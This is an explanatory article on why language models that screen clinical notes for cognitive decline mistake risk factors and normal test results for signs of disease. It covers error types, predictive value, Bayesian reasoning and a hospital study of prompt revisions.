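# Why language models read risk factors and normal results as signs of disease

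## The error and the task in which it occurs

Hospitals and medical researchers have begun to use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read clinicians' notes and report whether a patient shows signs of a disease. Some of the positive answers are based on risk factors, such as old age, smoking or high blood pressure, rather than signs of the disease itself. Others are based on the mere mention of a routine test, even though the result was normal. The best-documented case concerns memory and thinking in older adults, as does the example used here, in which the note and the patient are invented.

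> Annual wellness visit. 78-year-old woman with hypertension, on lisinopril. Mother had dementia. Denies memory problems. Mini-Cog 5/5. Continue current medication, return in one year.

The Mini-Cog is a short screening test in which the patient recalls three words and draws a clock face. The top score is five. Suppose a model receives this note with the question "Is this note indicative of any cognitive concern, yes or no?" Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) put that question to a small open model at the hospital group Mass General Brigham in *An Agentic AI Workflow for Detecting Cognitive Concerns in Real-world Data*. A cognitive concern here means any sign of decline in memory, attention, language or reasoning beyond normal ageing. The model would make the error if it answered yes because the patient is 78, has hypertension and a mother with dementia, and underwent cognitive screening.

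Every fact in that answer is true, but none is a finding of decline. A finding is a symptom, behaviour, examination result or test result observed in this patient.

| In the note | Kind of information | Meaning of the term |
|---|---|---|
| "78-year-old", "hypertension", "Mother had dementia" | Risk factor | A trait or condition that makes a disease more likely but is not a sign that the disease is present |
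| "Mini-Cog 5/5" | Normal screening result | The result of a routine test that shows no sign of the disease it looks for |
| "Denies memory problems" | Denied finding | A finding that the clinician recorded as absent |
| No word on what her family has noticed, or on how she manages her bills and tablets | Undocumented finding | A finding that the note does not mention either way |

The risk factors are real. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), in *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020), names age as the strongest known risk factor for cognitive impairment and also lists hypertension. The memory test was routine and not a sign of suspicion, since Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, added detection of cognitive impairment to its annual wellness visit in 2011. The lack of any mention of the family matters because most evaluations for cognitive impairment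 begin with a report from a patient or caregiver, or with a clinician's suspicion.

The right answer for this note is no because nobody has recorded a concern about the invented patient's cognition, but that does not mean she is well. A normal test result alone would not justify a no. Wang, Amariglio and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records*, studied 15,750 people aged 65 or over with a normal first cognitive test and found that 13.8 percent had a documented concern in the year before it. If the patient's daughter had told the doctor that her mother now repeats questions, the right answer would be yes, even with the same score of five out of five.

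The task is to report what clinicians have observed in the patient. One could defend the yes, because "indicative of any cognitive concern" is loose wording and a 78-year-old with hypertension does run a higher risk of dementia than a healthy 60-year-old, but that risk is about her future, or about people like her. A tool that estimates risk may properly count age, but it becomes a problem when users read the estimate as an observation. *Attitudes and Preferences Towards Screening for Dementia* (2024), a systematic review, reports patients' concern that people may mistake a risk score for a diagnosis.

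### From note to label

The text that a user gives a model is the prompt. *Large Language Models for Disease Diagnosis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides a typical diagnostic prompt into an instruction, context, input data and an indication of the output wanted. In the example, the question is the instruction, the note is the input, and "yes or no" indicates the output wanted. The model generates its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. No separate step sorts the note's phrases into the kinds in the table unless the prompt asks for it or the model writes out its reasoning first. A program then reduces the model's output to a label.

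*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale run of this procedure at the US National Institutes of Health. The researchers used a separate prompt for each combination of 380 notes, 29 conditions and 46 models, about half a million in all. The prompt told the model to finish with yes or no. Not every model did, so the researchers used another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to extract the answer from the free text. About 4 percent of the responses still yielded no answer.

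An uncertain answer is an output that can't be scored as yes or no, and how a study treats such answers can change its results substantially. Qwen 1 14B, an early Alibaba model, gave uncertain answers 65 percent of the time. It scored 58.7 percent overall when the researchers excluded those answers and 5.4 percent when they counted them as mistakes.

Reading notes this way is attractive mainly because the alternatives miss many patients. Diagnosis codes are easy to search, but clinicians and coders enter them mainly for billing. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the codes also vary between institutions, omit secondary diagnoses and often lag behind treatment. In *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment*, Kistler, Lynch and colleagues (2025) searched the records of primary care patients in North Carolina for 114 codes and for dementia drugs.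 The search found 27 of the 45 patients in whom chart reviewers had identified cognitive impairment. *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition* (2026) reports that codes identify 50 to 59 percent of dementia cases in national Medicare data, depending on how strict the definition of a case is.

Much of the missing information is in the prose of the notes, and there are far too many notes for people to read. The patients Wang and colleagues studied had 605,177 notes from a single year, and 1.2 percent of those notes mentioned a cognitive concern. Going through records to answer a fixed question is called chart review, and a model can do the first pass.

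Hospitals want the answers for screening. Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* describes a system meant to pick out patients who might need a formal assessment, which matters because new Alzheimer's drugs work best early. Researchers want the answers for choosing study participants. In *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation* (2026), a study of the normal size of the brain's fluid-filled spaces, researchers used a model to go through 210,761 clinical summaries so they could exclude people with dementia, cognitive impairment or structural brain disease. Most work on dementia is still limited to testing models, however. In *Application of large language models in early screening of Alzheimer's disease* (2026), Tian, Huang and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and found few that evaluated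 real clinical use.

### Three mistakes behind the same yes

At least three different mistakes can produce a wrong "yes", and they look the same once a program has reduced the model's answer to a label.

A model may count a risk factor as a finding, for example by concluding that a woman shows cognitive decline because she is 78 and hypertensive. The model has read the note correctly but inferred too much from it. The same error occurs outside dementia. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (2025), a model had to tell from hospital notes whether patients had been living in a care facility, and at the University of Maryland Medical System it wrongly answered yes 21 times. In three of those cases, the clinician had written that the patient needed help with daily activities but had not mentioned a facility. Patients who need such help are more likely to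 live in a care facility, just as older people are more likely to have dementia.

A model may also count a normal or denied finding as a positive one. "Denies memory problems" contains the words "memory problems", and "Mini-Cog 5/5" contains the name of a dementia screen. A model that registers the topic but misses the result will take both as signs of impairment. This is an error in reading assertion status, which is whether a clinician states a condition as present, absent, possible, hypothetical, past or belonging to someone else. The mother's dementia can cause either mistake. A model that attributes it to the patient has misread assertion status, whereas a model that attributes it to the mother and still answers yes has counted a risk factor.

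The third mistake is inventing symptoms. For example, the model answers yes because the patient "has been forgetting appointments", but the note does not say this. Zhou and colleagues define hallucination as output that is plausible but factually incorrect or unrelated to the input, and an invented symptom fits this definition. The model can invent symptoms without contradicting the note when the note leaves out relevant information. If it does not mention how the patient manages her bills, for instance, nothing in it contradicts a claim that she leaves them unpaid.

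Asking a model to quote its evidence helps to tell the mistakes apart. Wang and colleagues had their models copy out the relevant passage with each yes or no, and Mukherjee and colleagues used a program to check whether quoted passages occurred in the notes. If the passage is missing, the model probably invented it. Otherwise, a person can see whether it describes a symptom, a risk factor or a normal result. Wang and colleagues report both "overinterpretation" and hallucination from Med42-v2-8B, a small model tuned on clinical text, so one model can make more than one of these mistakes.

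The quotation is limited evidence, because a model can cite one phrase when another influenced its answer more. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* gives this warning about its own analysis of the reasons models gave in psychiatric screening. The 2026 paper also describes the opposite error, in which models missed anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Their stated reasons in these cases often included explicit symptoms alongside remarks about good coping or support from friends. Background information can evidently sway an answer towards no as well as yes.

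### What a wrong label costs

A false positive is a "yes" for a patient without the condition. The harm depends on what happens next. If a clinician opens the chart, sees a normal Mini-Cog and dismisses the flag, the clinician loses a few minutes. If the flag leads to a work-up, the patient may undergo blood tests, brain imaging, and a medical and neuropsychological evaluation, which the USPSTF lists as possible follow-up to a positive screen. A patient who is then misdiagnosed may also take drugs that can slow the heart and cause falls.

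The label itself can do harm. *Early Dementia Screening* (2016) lists depression, stigma, and the loss of a job or driving licence among the possible consequences of a positive diagnosis, and warns that misdiagnosis can send people to the wrong services. But the USPSTF found little direct evidence on the harms of false positives. The one screening trial it could review, with 4,005 participants, showed no added depression or anxiety. Two-thirds of those who screened positive in that trial refused the follow-up assessment, so it provides little evidence about people who complete a work-up after a false positive.

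A wrong label may also stay in the record after the visit. Mukherjee and colleagues note that templates and copy-and-paste have filled electronic records with redundant text. None of these studies traced a model's mistaken label through later notes, but it is easy to see how one could spread. Once "cognitive concern" is in a problem list, the next clinician may copy it, and it will appear as a stated fact in the next model's input.

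False negatives, the cases a model misses, also harm patients. According to the USPSTF, between 29 and 76 percent of patients with dementia go unrecognised in primary care. Unrecognised impairment can lead to bad financial decisions and medicines not taken as prescribed, and a late diagnosis can deprive a patient of treatment for a reversible cause or of the chance to plan while still able to. In hospital, even an established diagnosis can be overlooked, and *Failure to Re-identify and Manage Known Dementia Associated With Hospital Readmission* (2025), an Australian cohort study, links this failure to readmission and length of stay. This does not show that flagging more people helps. The USPSTF found no trial that clearly showed a benefit from screening for cognitive impairment, and recommends neither for nor against it.

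### Counting the errors

Three measures describe how often a model errs in each direction. In an invented example, careful human readers find a cognitive concern in the notes of 20 out of 100 patients.

| | Concern present | No concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Model answers no | 2 | 64 | 66 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, which is 18 of 20, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model clears, which is 64 of 80, or 80 percent. The model wrongly flags the other 16, including the woman with the normal Mini-Cog, so the false positive rate is 20 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which is 18 of 34, or 53 percent. Nearly half of the flags are therefore wrong, even though sensitivity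 and specificity are both fairly high.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If the invented model keeps the same sensitivity and specificity but the prevalence of cognitive impairment is 8.6 percent, as Kistler and colleagues found in primary care, its positive predictive value falls to 30 percent, so seven in ten flags would be false. The error affects healthy people who appear to be at risk, so it does the most harm in settings such as routine screening, where they are the great majority.

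The way a study picks its test cases can also distort these figures. Wang and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97.8 percent and a positive predictive value of 64.7 percent for Med42-v2-8B. They checked three passages that the model flagged for every one that it cleared. This gives a fair estimate of how many flags are right. But the reported sensitivity is probably too high, because missed cases are among the cleared passages, which far outnumber the flagged ones in the full set of notes.

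Mukherjee and colleagues report recall and precision, the computer science terms for sensitivity and positive predictive value. Across their 29 conditions, Llama 3 8B, the small Meta model that Tian, Wang and colleagues had used for cognitive concerns, reached a recall of 83.8 percent and a precision of 34.6 percent. About two of every three positive answers were wrong. The larger Llama 3 70B more than doubled the precision, to 74.6 percent, but its recall was lower, at 67.4 percent. Both models date from 2024. The precision figures don't show how many of the false positives came from risk factors, how many from misread results and how many from invention.

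## What a risk factor and a normal result say about disease

Both a risk factor and a normal test result should affect a reader's estimate of how likely a disease is, and medicine has a standard method for working out by how much. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) describes the method as clinical guidelines teach it. Before the test, the clinician estimates the probability of disease from experience, from how common the disease is or from a risk calculator. After the test, the clinician revises the estimate with Bayes' theorem, using the test's sensitivity and specificity, often with an online calculator or a printed chart.

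The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. In this form Bayes' theorem is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before a new piece of information, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common that information is among people with the disease than among people without it. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them alone. For a test, the ratios follow from sensitivity and specificity:

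likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

likelihood ratio of a normal result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

### A worked example

In an invented example, 10 percent of a clinic's patients have cognitive impairment, having a mother with dementia doubles a patient's odds of impairment, and a memory test has 90 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, and a normal result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.125.

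| What the reader knows | Latest likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the clinic's average | – | 0.111 | 10% |
| Mother had dementia | 2 | 0.222 | 18% |
| Mother had dementia, test normal | 0.125 | 0.028 | 2.7% |
| Mother had dementia, normal test misread as positive | 4.5 | 1.000 | 50% |

The normal result outweighs the risk factor, leaving the patient's probability of disease well below the clinic's average. Misreading that result as positive multiplies the final odds by 36, whereas the risk factor only doubles them. A risk factor would have to multiply the odds by 72 to bring this patient to 50 percent despite the normal result. So if a model gives such a patient a 50 percent chance of disease, it has either misread the test or given the family history far too much weight.

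The multiplication assumes that the test errs equally often in people with and without the risk factor, and that the error rates are known. If the sensitivity could be anywhere between 70 and 90 percent, the last correct figure in the table becomes a range of 2.7 to 7.7 percent. Obradović and Ziegler study what happens when the error rates are even less certain. A test whose sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 100 percent is uninformative, because both its likelihood ratios are 1. If the plausible error rates include such a pair as well as others, the range of possible probabilities extends above and below the starting estimate after either a normal or an abnormal result, so the test only adds uncertainty. Obradović and Ziegler re-examined an influential study of chest scans for COVID-19, which had reported a sensitivity of 96.5 percent against an imperfect reference test, and found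 its data consistent with this outcome.

The probability of disease after a test result also depends on the starting probability, just as positive predictive value depends on prevalence, so doctors are right to care about risk factors. *Machine Learning Models for Glycemic Prediction* (2026), a review of software for people with diabetes, gives a likelihood ratio of 3.86 for a positive prediction. That ratio raises a starting probability of 5 percent to about 17 percent, and one of 30 percent to about 62 percent.

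### The probability of disease and the signs on record

This arithmetic gives the probability that the patient has the disease, whereas the purpose of chart review is usually to find what clinicians have recorded. Loose wording in a prompt, such as "indicative of", "evidence of", "consistent with" or "suggests", makes it unclear which of the two is wanted.

The table below takes the invented note about the 78-year-old woman and adds one sentence from her daughter.

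| In the note | Effect on the probability of impairment | Is it a recorded sign of impairment? |
|---|---|---|
| "78-year-old", "Mother had dementia" | Raises it | No |
| "Mini-Cog 5/5" | Lowers it | No |
| "Denies memory problems" | Lowers it a little, since people with impairment may not notice it | No |
| Added: "Daughter says she repeats questions" | Raises it | Yes |

A risk factor, however strong, changes the probability of disease but does not add a sign to the record. If age and family history together put a patient's probability at 90 percent, the correct answer to "has anyone recorded a sign?" would still be no. The daughter's remark, by contrast, is a recorded sign even if the cause turns out to be poor hearing and the probability of dementia was low all along.

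Background can legitimately help with reading the record in one way, by clarifying an ambiguous phrase. "Struggling with words lately" might describe a failing memory in a woman of 78 and a new language course in a woman of 30, and a sensible reader uses age to decide which. The invented note contains no such phrase to interpret.

### Counting the same fact twice

Even when the user wants the probability, a model can give age too much weight by counting it twice. The starting figure of 10 percent has to describe some group of people. If that group is all adults, learning that the patient is 78 is new information and should raise the odds. But if it is women in their late seventies, the 10 percent already includes the effect of age, and doubling the odds because she is 78 would raise the probability to 18 percent without any new information to justify it.

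In the example, counting the woman's age again would still inflate the estimate after a normal test result. With a starting probability of 10 percent, she should end at 1.4 percent, but the mistake would put her at 2.7 percent. That error is small in absolute terms and would not by itself change the answer from no to yes. But notes about older people tend to list several risk factors that overlap. Hypertension is more common in old age, so a likelihood ratio for hypertension that comes from adults of all ages partly measures age. Multiplying it by a separate ratio for age counts some of the same risk twice, and each additional overlapping factor can add to the overestimate. The correct method is to use ratios measured among people of similar age.

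Prompts make this easy to get wrong. A user may write that the notes come from older patients at high risk of dementia, and each note then repeats the age and diagnoses that put the patient at risk.

### When the order for a test is a clue

The best argument for a model that answers yes when a record mentions a memory test is that doctors rarely test at random. Velthove, Leufkens and colleagues (2010) point out in *Testing bias in clinical databases* that physicians order tests more often when they expect an abnormal result, because testing costs money and burdens the patient. A doctor who orders a memory test may have noticed something in the consulting room and not written it down. In that case, the order carries information that is nowhere else in the record.

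Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether the test had been ordered predicted survival, regardless of the result. The timing of the order (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test) predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped.

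In their most striking example, patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 a.m. had a three-year survival rate of 85.4 percent, while patients with an abnormally high count from a test at 4 p.m. had a rate of 91.4 percent. Here the circumstances of the test outweighed its normal result, because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and so the hour of the test reflected the doctors' judgement of how ill the patient was.

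Sick patients also have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared anaesthetists' ratings of the health of 10,000 patients with the amount of data in the patients' records for the year before their anaesthetic. After the researchers adjusted for age, diagnosis and type of operation, patients with a life-threatening illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A long record with many tests is therefore itself a weak sign of illness.

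In the worked example, the normal result divides the odds by 8, so the test order would need a likelihood ratio above 8 for the patient to end up more likely to be impaired than she was before anyone ordered the test. Suppose doctors order the test three times as often for impaired patients as for others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. The order would then raise her probability of impairment from 18 to 40 percent, and the normal result would lower it to 7.7 percent.

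A ratio above 8 is hard to reach in a practice that tests often. A practice that tests 10 percent of its unimpaired patients would have to test more than 80 percent of its impaired ones, which seems unlikely given how much dementia goes unrecognised in primary care. A practice that tests only 2 percent of its unimpaired patients would need to test just over 16 percent of its impaired ones, which is more plausible. So in a clinic that seldom tests, and does so only when someone is worried, the order for a test could be stronger evidence of impairment than a normal result is against it.

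The figures from Boston are mostly much lower. Agniel and colleagues found that, among patients of the same age, sex and race, those with an order for a white cell count had 1.45 times the odds of death of those without one. That number is for death, not a particular disease, so it can't be applied to memory tests, but it gives a sense of scale. The 4 a.m. result could outweigh a normal count because a normal count is weak evidence. Patients with a normal count had a survival rate of 94.3 percent, against 92.9 percent for everyone tested, which gives a likelihood ratio for death of about 0.8. A normal result on the memory test in the example is stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.125.

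A test order also has to be selective to be evidence of disease. If a clinic gives the Mini-Cog to every patient at the annual visit, impaired and unimpaired patients are equally likely to have an order for it in their notes, so the order's likelihood ratio is 1. The ratio can fall below 1, because people who come for check-ups may be healthier than people who don't. Agniel and colleagues found that orders for 211 tests were associated with lower survival and orders for 22 with higher survival. The 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests that the hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

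Even in hospital, a doctor's request for a test does not always make an abnormal result more likely. At the Dutch hospital that Velthove and colleagues studied, the laboratory's machines measured neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, in every blood sample, so the researchers could compare counts that doctors had requested with counts they had not. At admission, 33 percent of the patients with requested counts had abnormally high values, compared with 44 percent of the others. Heart disease accounted for most of the difference in average counts.

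Researchers who want to predict disease can check how much of their result depends on doctors' suspicions. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, trained a model on the blood tests of 3,905 cancer patients. Because tests shortly before a diagnosis might be part of the work-up for it, they repeated the analysis without any complication recorded in the first 90 days after the tests. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, where guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC fell by at most 0.062, from starting values between 0.65 and 0.75, so the model was not simply detecting work-ups already under way.

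A test ordered on suspicion is a hint that a sign exists, but the order is still not a recorded sign. If the clinician wrote down the reason for the order ("daughter worried about memory, will test today"), that reason is the finding, and a reader who also counts the order counts the same worry twice.

### How well models estimate the probability of disease

Recent results are mixed on whether models weigh such information sensibly. The newest model in the studies of probability estimates described here is OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, and several of those studies used much smaller models.

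Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how models revise an estimate as a patient's condition changes. Using intensive care records, they asked for the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, they kept the earlier assessment fixed and added breathing measurements that were either worse or better by a matched amount. Strongly worse measurements raised the estimate by 45 percentage points on average, while strongly better ones lowered it by 26. Part of that gap arose because low estimates have more room to rise than to fall. After the researchers corrected for this, the imbalance remained for moderate and strong evidence but was slightly reversed for subtle evidence. In roughly one case in ten, better measurements did not lower the estimate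 at all. If the same holds for diagnosis, which the study did not test, the model would give normal results too little weight.

The study also shows a model counting the same evidence twice. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a patient's current measurements and what they presented as its own earlier estimate, and varied only the estimate. Changing it from 10 to 90 percent moved the new answer by 26 points. Bayes' theorem requires the starting probability to matter, but a model's earlier estimate for the same patient largely repeats the same evidence. When Zeng and Zhang gave the model its real earlier estimates, its error grew in 46 percent of cases and shrank in 30 percent. Average error rose in all eight small and medium-sized models they tested. Warning Qwen3-8B in the prompt that the earlier estimate might be wrong slightly increased its average error. The model was already poor at this task,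 with an AUROC of 0.545, though matching patients by age and sex had removed two useful clues.

A user can ask a model for both a percentage and a yes or no, to separate risk from decision. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two answers fit together. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout received short descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two sets of childhood illnesses. Each model stated a probability in one conversation and chose a diagnosis, or declined to, in another. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choice helped predict who was ill even when the stated probability was already known, so the probability did not capture everything the model had drawn from the description. The discrepancy was small for the stronger models. Adding the choice cut prediction error by about 5 percent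 for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. The choices mostly became more positive as the stated probability rose. A percentage from a strong model is therefore a fair but incomplete guide to its yes or no, which also depends on the model's threshold for a yes.

The same researchers checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with one another. When an attribute is left out of a patient's description, the probability of disease should equal the average of the probabilities given each possible value of that attribute, weighted by how likely each value is. The language models' probabilities usually differed from this average by much more than a conventional statistical model's did. A model could pass this check and still be wrong about the disease, because the check only tests consistency.

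Older open models were very inaccurate. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, turned the vital signs and blood results of 660 hospital patients into text and asked Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. The percentages the models wrote had an average AUROC of 0.51, which is close to guessing. The researchers also took probabilities from the internal scores for "yes" and "no", and these all fell between 32 and 34 percent for sick and healthy patients alike.

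Only 11 percent of the patients had heart failure, but Llama 3 70B's written estimates for it were off by 77 percentage points on average, so the model must have been greatly overestimating. Adding the patient's sex to the text reduced the average gap to 1 point, a change that no fact about sex and heart failure could justify. A conventional classifier trained on the models' internal representations did much better than the written estimates, and for sepsis it nearly matched one trained on the raw data. The representations evidently held usable information from the text that the models' stated percentages did not reflect.

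Arithmetic is probably not the main obstacle. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two hospital workers was the doctor, given that one of them had performed surgery. Both models came close to the answer Bayes' theorem gives from their own estimates. But the order of the questions changed the result. Claude gave 100 percent every time if the researchers first asked how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, and a median of 95 percent if they asked that last.

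Models also do better once they have the whole case. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes an April 2026 study (HealthDay, 2026) of 21 models, which were good at naming the final diagnosis from comprehensive information but weaker at listing the possibilities when information was lacking. The study did not test probability estimates, but a reader has to form a starting estimate when information is scarce.

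In the best-known comparison with doctors, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-4 five short cases that 553 clinicians had already answered in a survey, and ran each case 100 times. The table gives the median estimates for the four realistic cases. Each cell lists the correct range, then GPT-4's estimate, then the clinicians' estimate, in percent.

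| Case | Before the test | After a positive result | After a normal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42 / 72 / 80 | 46–65 / 95 / 95 | 10–19 / 25 / 50 |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3 / 1 / 5 | 3–9 / 8 / 50 | under 0.05 / 0.2 / 5 |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4 / 3 / 10 | 2–11 / 69 / 70 | 0.4–3 / 5 / 5 |
| Suspected urinary infection | 0–1 / 26 / 20 | 0–8 / 90 / 80 | 0–0.1 / 5 / 5 |

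In every case, GPT-4's estimates had a smaller average error than the clinicians' both before the test and after a normal result. In the fifth case, a pure calculation, it gave the correct 2 percent after a positive result, while the clinicians' median estimate was 95 percent. But most of its estimates for the realistic cases were too high, and those after a positive result were far off. In the heart case, the correct figures imply that a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 2 or 3. GPT-4's median estimates, 3 percent before the test and 69 percent after a positive result, imply a factor of about 70. A model that gives positive results this much weight will greatly overestimate the chance of disease if it mistakes a normal result for a positive one.

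The urinary case is closest to the error in the invented note. The patient had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms of infection, so the right estimate was close to zero throughout, but the question presented the case as a urinary tract infection. Rodman and colleagues report that some clinicians noticed the difference, while GPT-4's answers did not reflect it.

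## The hospital-notes study that identified the error

Tian and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to look for cognitive concerns in 3,338 notes from 200 patients at Mass General Brigham, and their results show how much a prompt's wording can change the number of false alarms. Patients had about 17 notes each on average, which left many chances for false alarms. The researchers developed their prompts on a refinement set of 100 patients, 50 of whom had cognitive concerns. They then tested the prompts on a validation set of the other 100 patients, 33 of whom had concerns.

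The labels for who had a concern come from a chart review that Moura, Festa and colleagues (2021) describe in *Identifying Medicare beneficiaries with dementia*. Two neurologists and two psychiatrists reviewed patients' medical records using a standard procedure. The review was designed to check the accuracy of diagnosis codes in Medicare claims, not to test a model that sees only the notes, and this difference matters for some of the results below.

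The study compared two ways of improving a prompt. In one, experts read the model's mistakes and rewrote the instructions by hand. In the other, software did the rewriting.

### The prompts that experts wrote

The starting prompt, P0, was the bare question about "any cognitive concern" quoted at the beginning. It leaves the model to decide what a cognitive concern is and what counts as evidence of one. The experts revised it four times, producing XP1 through XP4. XP3 added an exclusion rule, an instruction that tells the model what not to count as evidence, such as a risk factor or a normal screening result. XP3 also changed several other instructions.

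The table gives the validation results for the starting prompt and three of the rewrites.

| Prompt | Wrongly flagged, of 67 without a concern | Missed, of 33 with a concern | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 29 (43%) | 3 (9%) | 32 |
| XP1 | 13 (19%) | 6 (18%) | 19 |
| XP3 | 1 (1%) | 14 (42%) | 15 |
| XP4 | 2 (3%) | 10 (30%) | 12 |

With the bare question, the model flagged more than four in ten of the patients who had no concern. XP3 almost eliminated these false alarms, but the model then missed 14 of the 33 patients it should have flagged. XP4 caught four of those 14 but added one false alarm.

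XP4 made the fewest errors in total, but that makes it the best prompt only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Moving from P0 to XP4 avoids 27 false alarms and adds 7 misses, so the change is an improvement only if a miss is less than about four times as bad as a false alarm (27/7 ≈ 3.9). A missed case of dementia is surely worse than four brief chart checks, but perhaps not worse than four rounds of brain imaging and specialist appointments.

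Compared with P0, XP1 avoids 16 false alarms but has 3 more misses, or about five false alarms avoided for each extra miss. Compared with XP1, XP4 avoids 11 more false alarms but has another 4 misses, or just under three for each. A hospital that considers a miss as bad as four false alarms should therefore prefer XP1 to both P0 and XP4. XP3 makes sense only for a hospital that would rather miss four patients than raise one more false alarm, which is hard to imagine in screening.

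These ratios of false alarms avoided to additional misses also depend on the share of patients who are impaired. If that share were 8.6 percent, the rate Kistler and colleagues found in primary care, the same error percentages would mean about 20 false alarms avoided for each additional miss, and XP4 would look much better.

### How much of the improvement is due to the exclusion rule

The study does not establish whether telling the model to ignore risk factors caused the fall from 29 false alarms to 2. XP3 changed several instructions at once, and the researchers did not test it without the exclusion rule. Any of the other changes, or the combination, might have caused the fall.

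The order of the revisions also counts against crediting the rule with the whole improvement. Of the 27 false alarms that disappeared between P0 and XP4, 16 were already gone at XP1, two revisions before the rule was added. The changes made between XP1 and XP3, which included more than the rule, can explain the loss of at most 12 of the 13 false alarms that remained after XP1.

Tian and colleagues also do not count the false alarms by cause. An exclusion rule aimed at risk factors would probably do little about symptoms that the model invented. Without counts by cause from before and after the rule was added, readers cannot tell whether it removed the errors it was written for.

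The counts suggest that the longer prompts helped the model tell patients with real concerns from those without, rather than just making it more reluctant to flag anyone. If every patient in the validation set received an answer that could be scored, P0 flagged 30 patients correctly and 29 wrongly. A model that became reluctant at random would have lost both kinds of flag at the same rate. With XP4, it lost 27 of the 29 wrong flags (93 percent) but only 7 of the 30 right ones (23 percent), so the share of flags that were right rose from 51 to 92 percent. But a general demand for stronger evidence, with no mention of risk factors, would produce the same pattern, because patients with real concerns tend to have stronger evidence in their notes.

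Running XP3 twice on the same notes, once with the exclusion rule and once without it, would have settled much of this cheaply.

### What happens when uncertain answers disappear

On the refinement set, XP3 has a reported specificity of 1.00, calculated from only 23 of the 50 patients without concerns. The calculation excludes the other 27 because the model gave uncertain answers for them.

| XP3, 50 refinement patients without a concern | Patients |
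|---|---|
| Correctly cleared | 23 |
| Wrongly flagged | 0 |
| Uncertain | 27 |

Specificity is 100 percent (23 of 23) if the uncertain answers are left out and 46 percent (23 of 50) if they count as mistakes. A reader who sees only "1.00" would not know that the model gave uncertain answers in 27 of the 50 cases.

Medical researchers have met this problem with older tests, such as scans too blurred to read. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, reviewed 110 articles on the subject and warned that leaving out in-between results can exaggerate accuracy. The patients who remain are clearly ill or clearly well, and a test does best on those. The same probably applies here. A note that doesn't mention cognition is easy to clear, but one that combines old age, a family history and a normal memory test is more likely to leave a small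 model uncertain. If so, the 27 missing patients include many of those on whom the error is most likely.

The stricter convention is called "intention to diagnose". According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, it counts an indeterminate result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, which tested ChatGPT on 300 ovarian and other pelvic masses, uses this rule for its main analysis and also reports the results without the inconclusive answers. But the rule treats "I can't tell" the same as a wrong answer, and Stahlmann and colleagues cite work showing that it too can bias the estimates substantially. The radiology guide's other recommendation is to avoid the choice by reporting positive, negative and indeterminate results separately, as in the small table above.

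Whether a hospital should count uncertain answers as false alarms depends on how it handles them. If staff have to read the chart whenever the model is uncertain, the 27 patients take as much staff time as 27 false alarms. If the system skips uncertain cases without alerting staff, no healthy patient gets a false alarm, but the system also misses patients with real concerns whose answers are uncertain.

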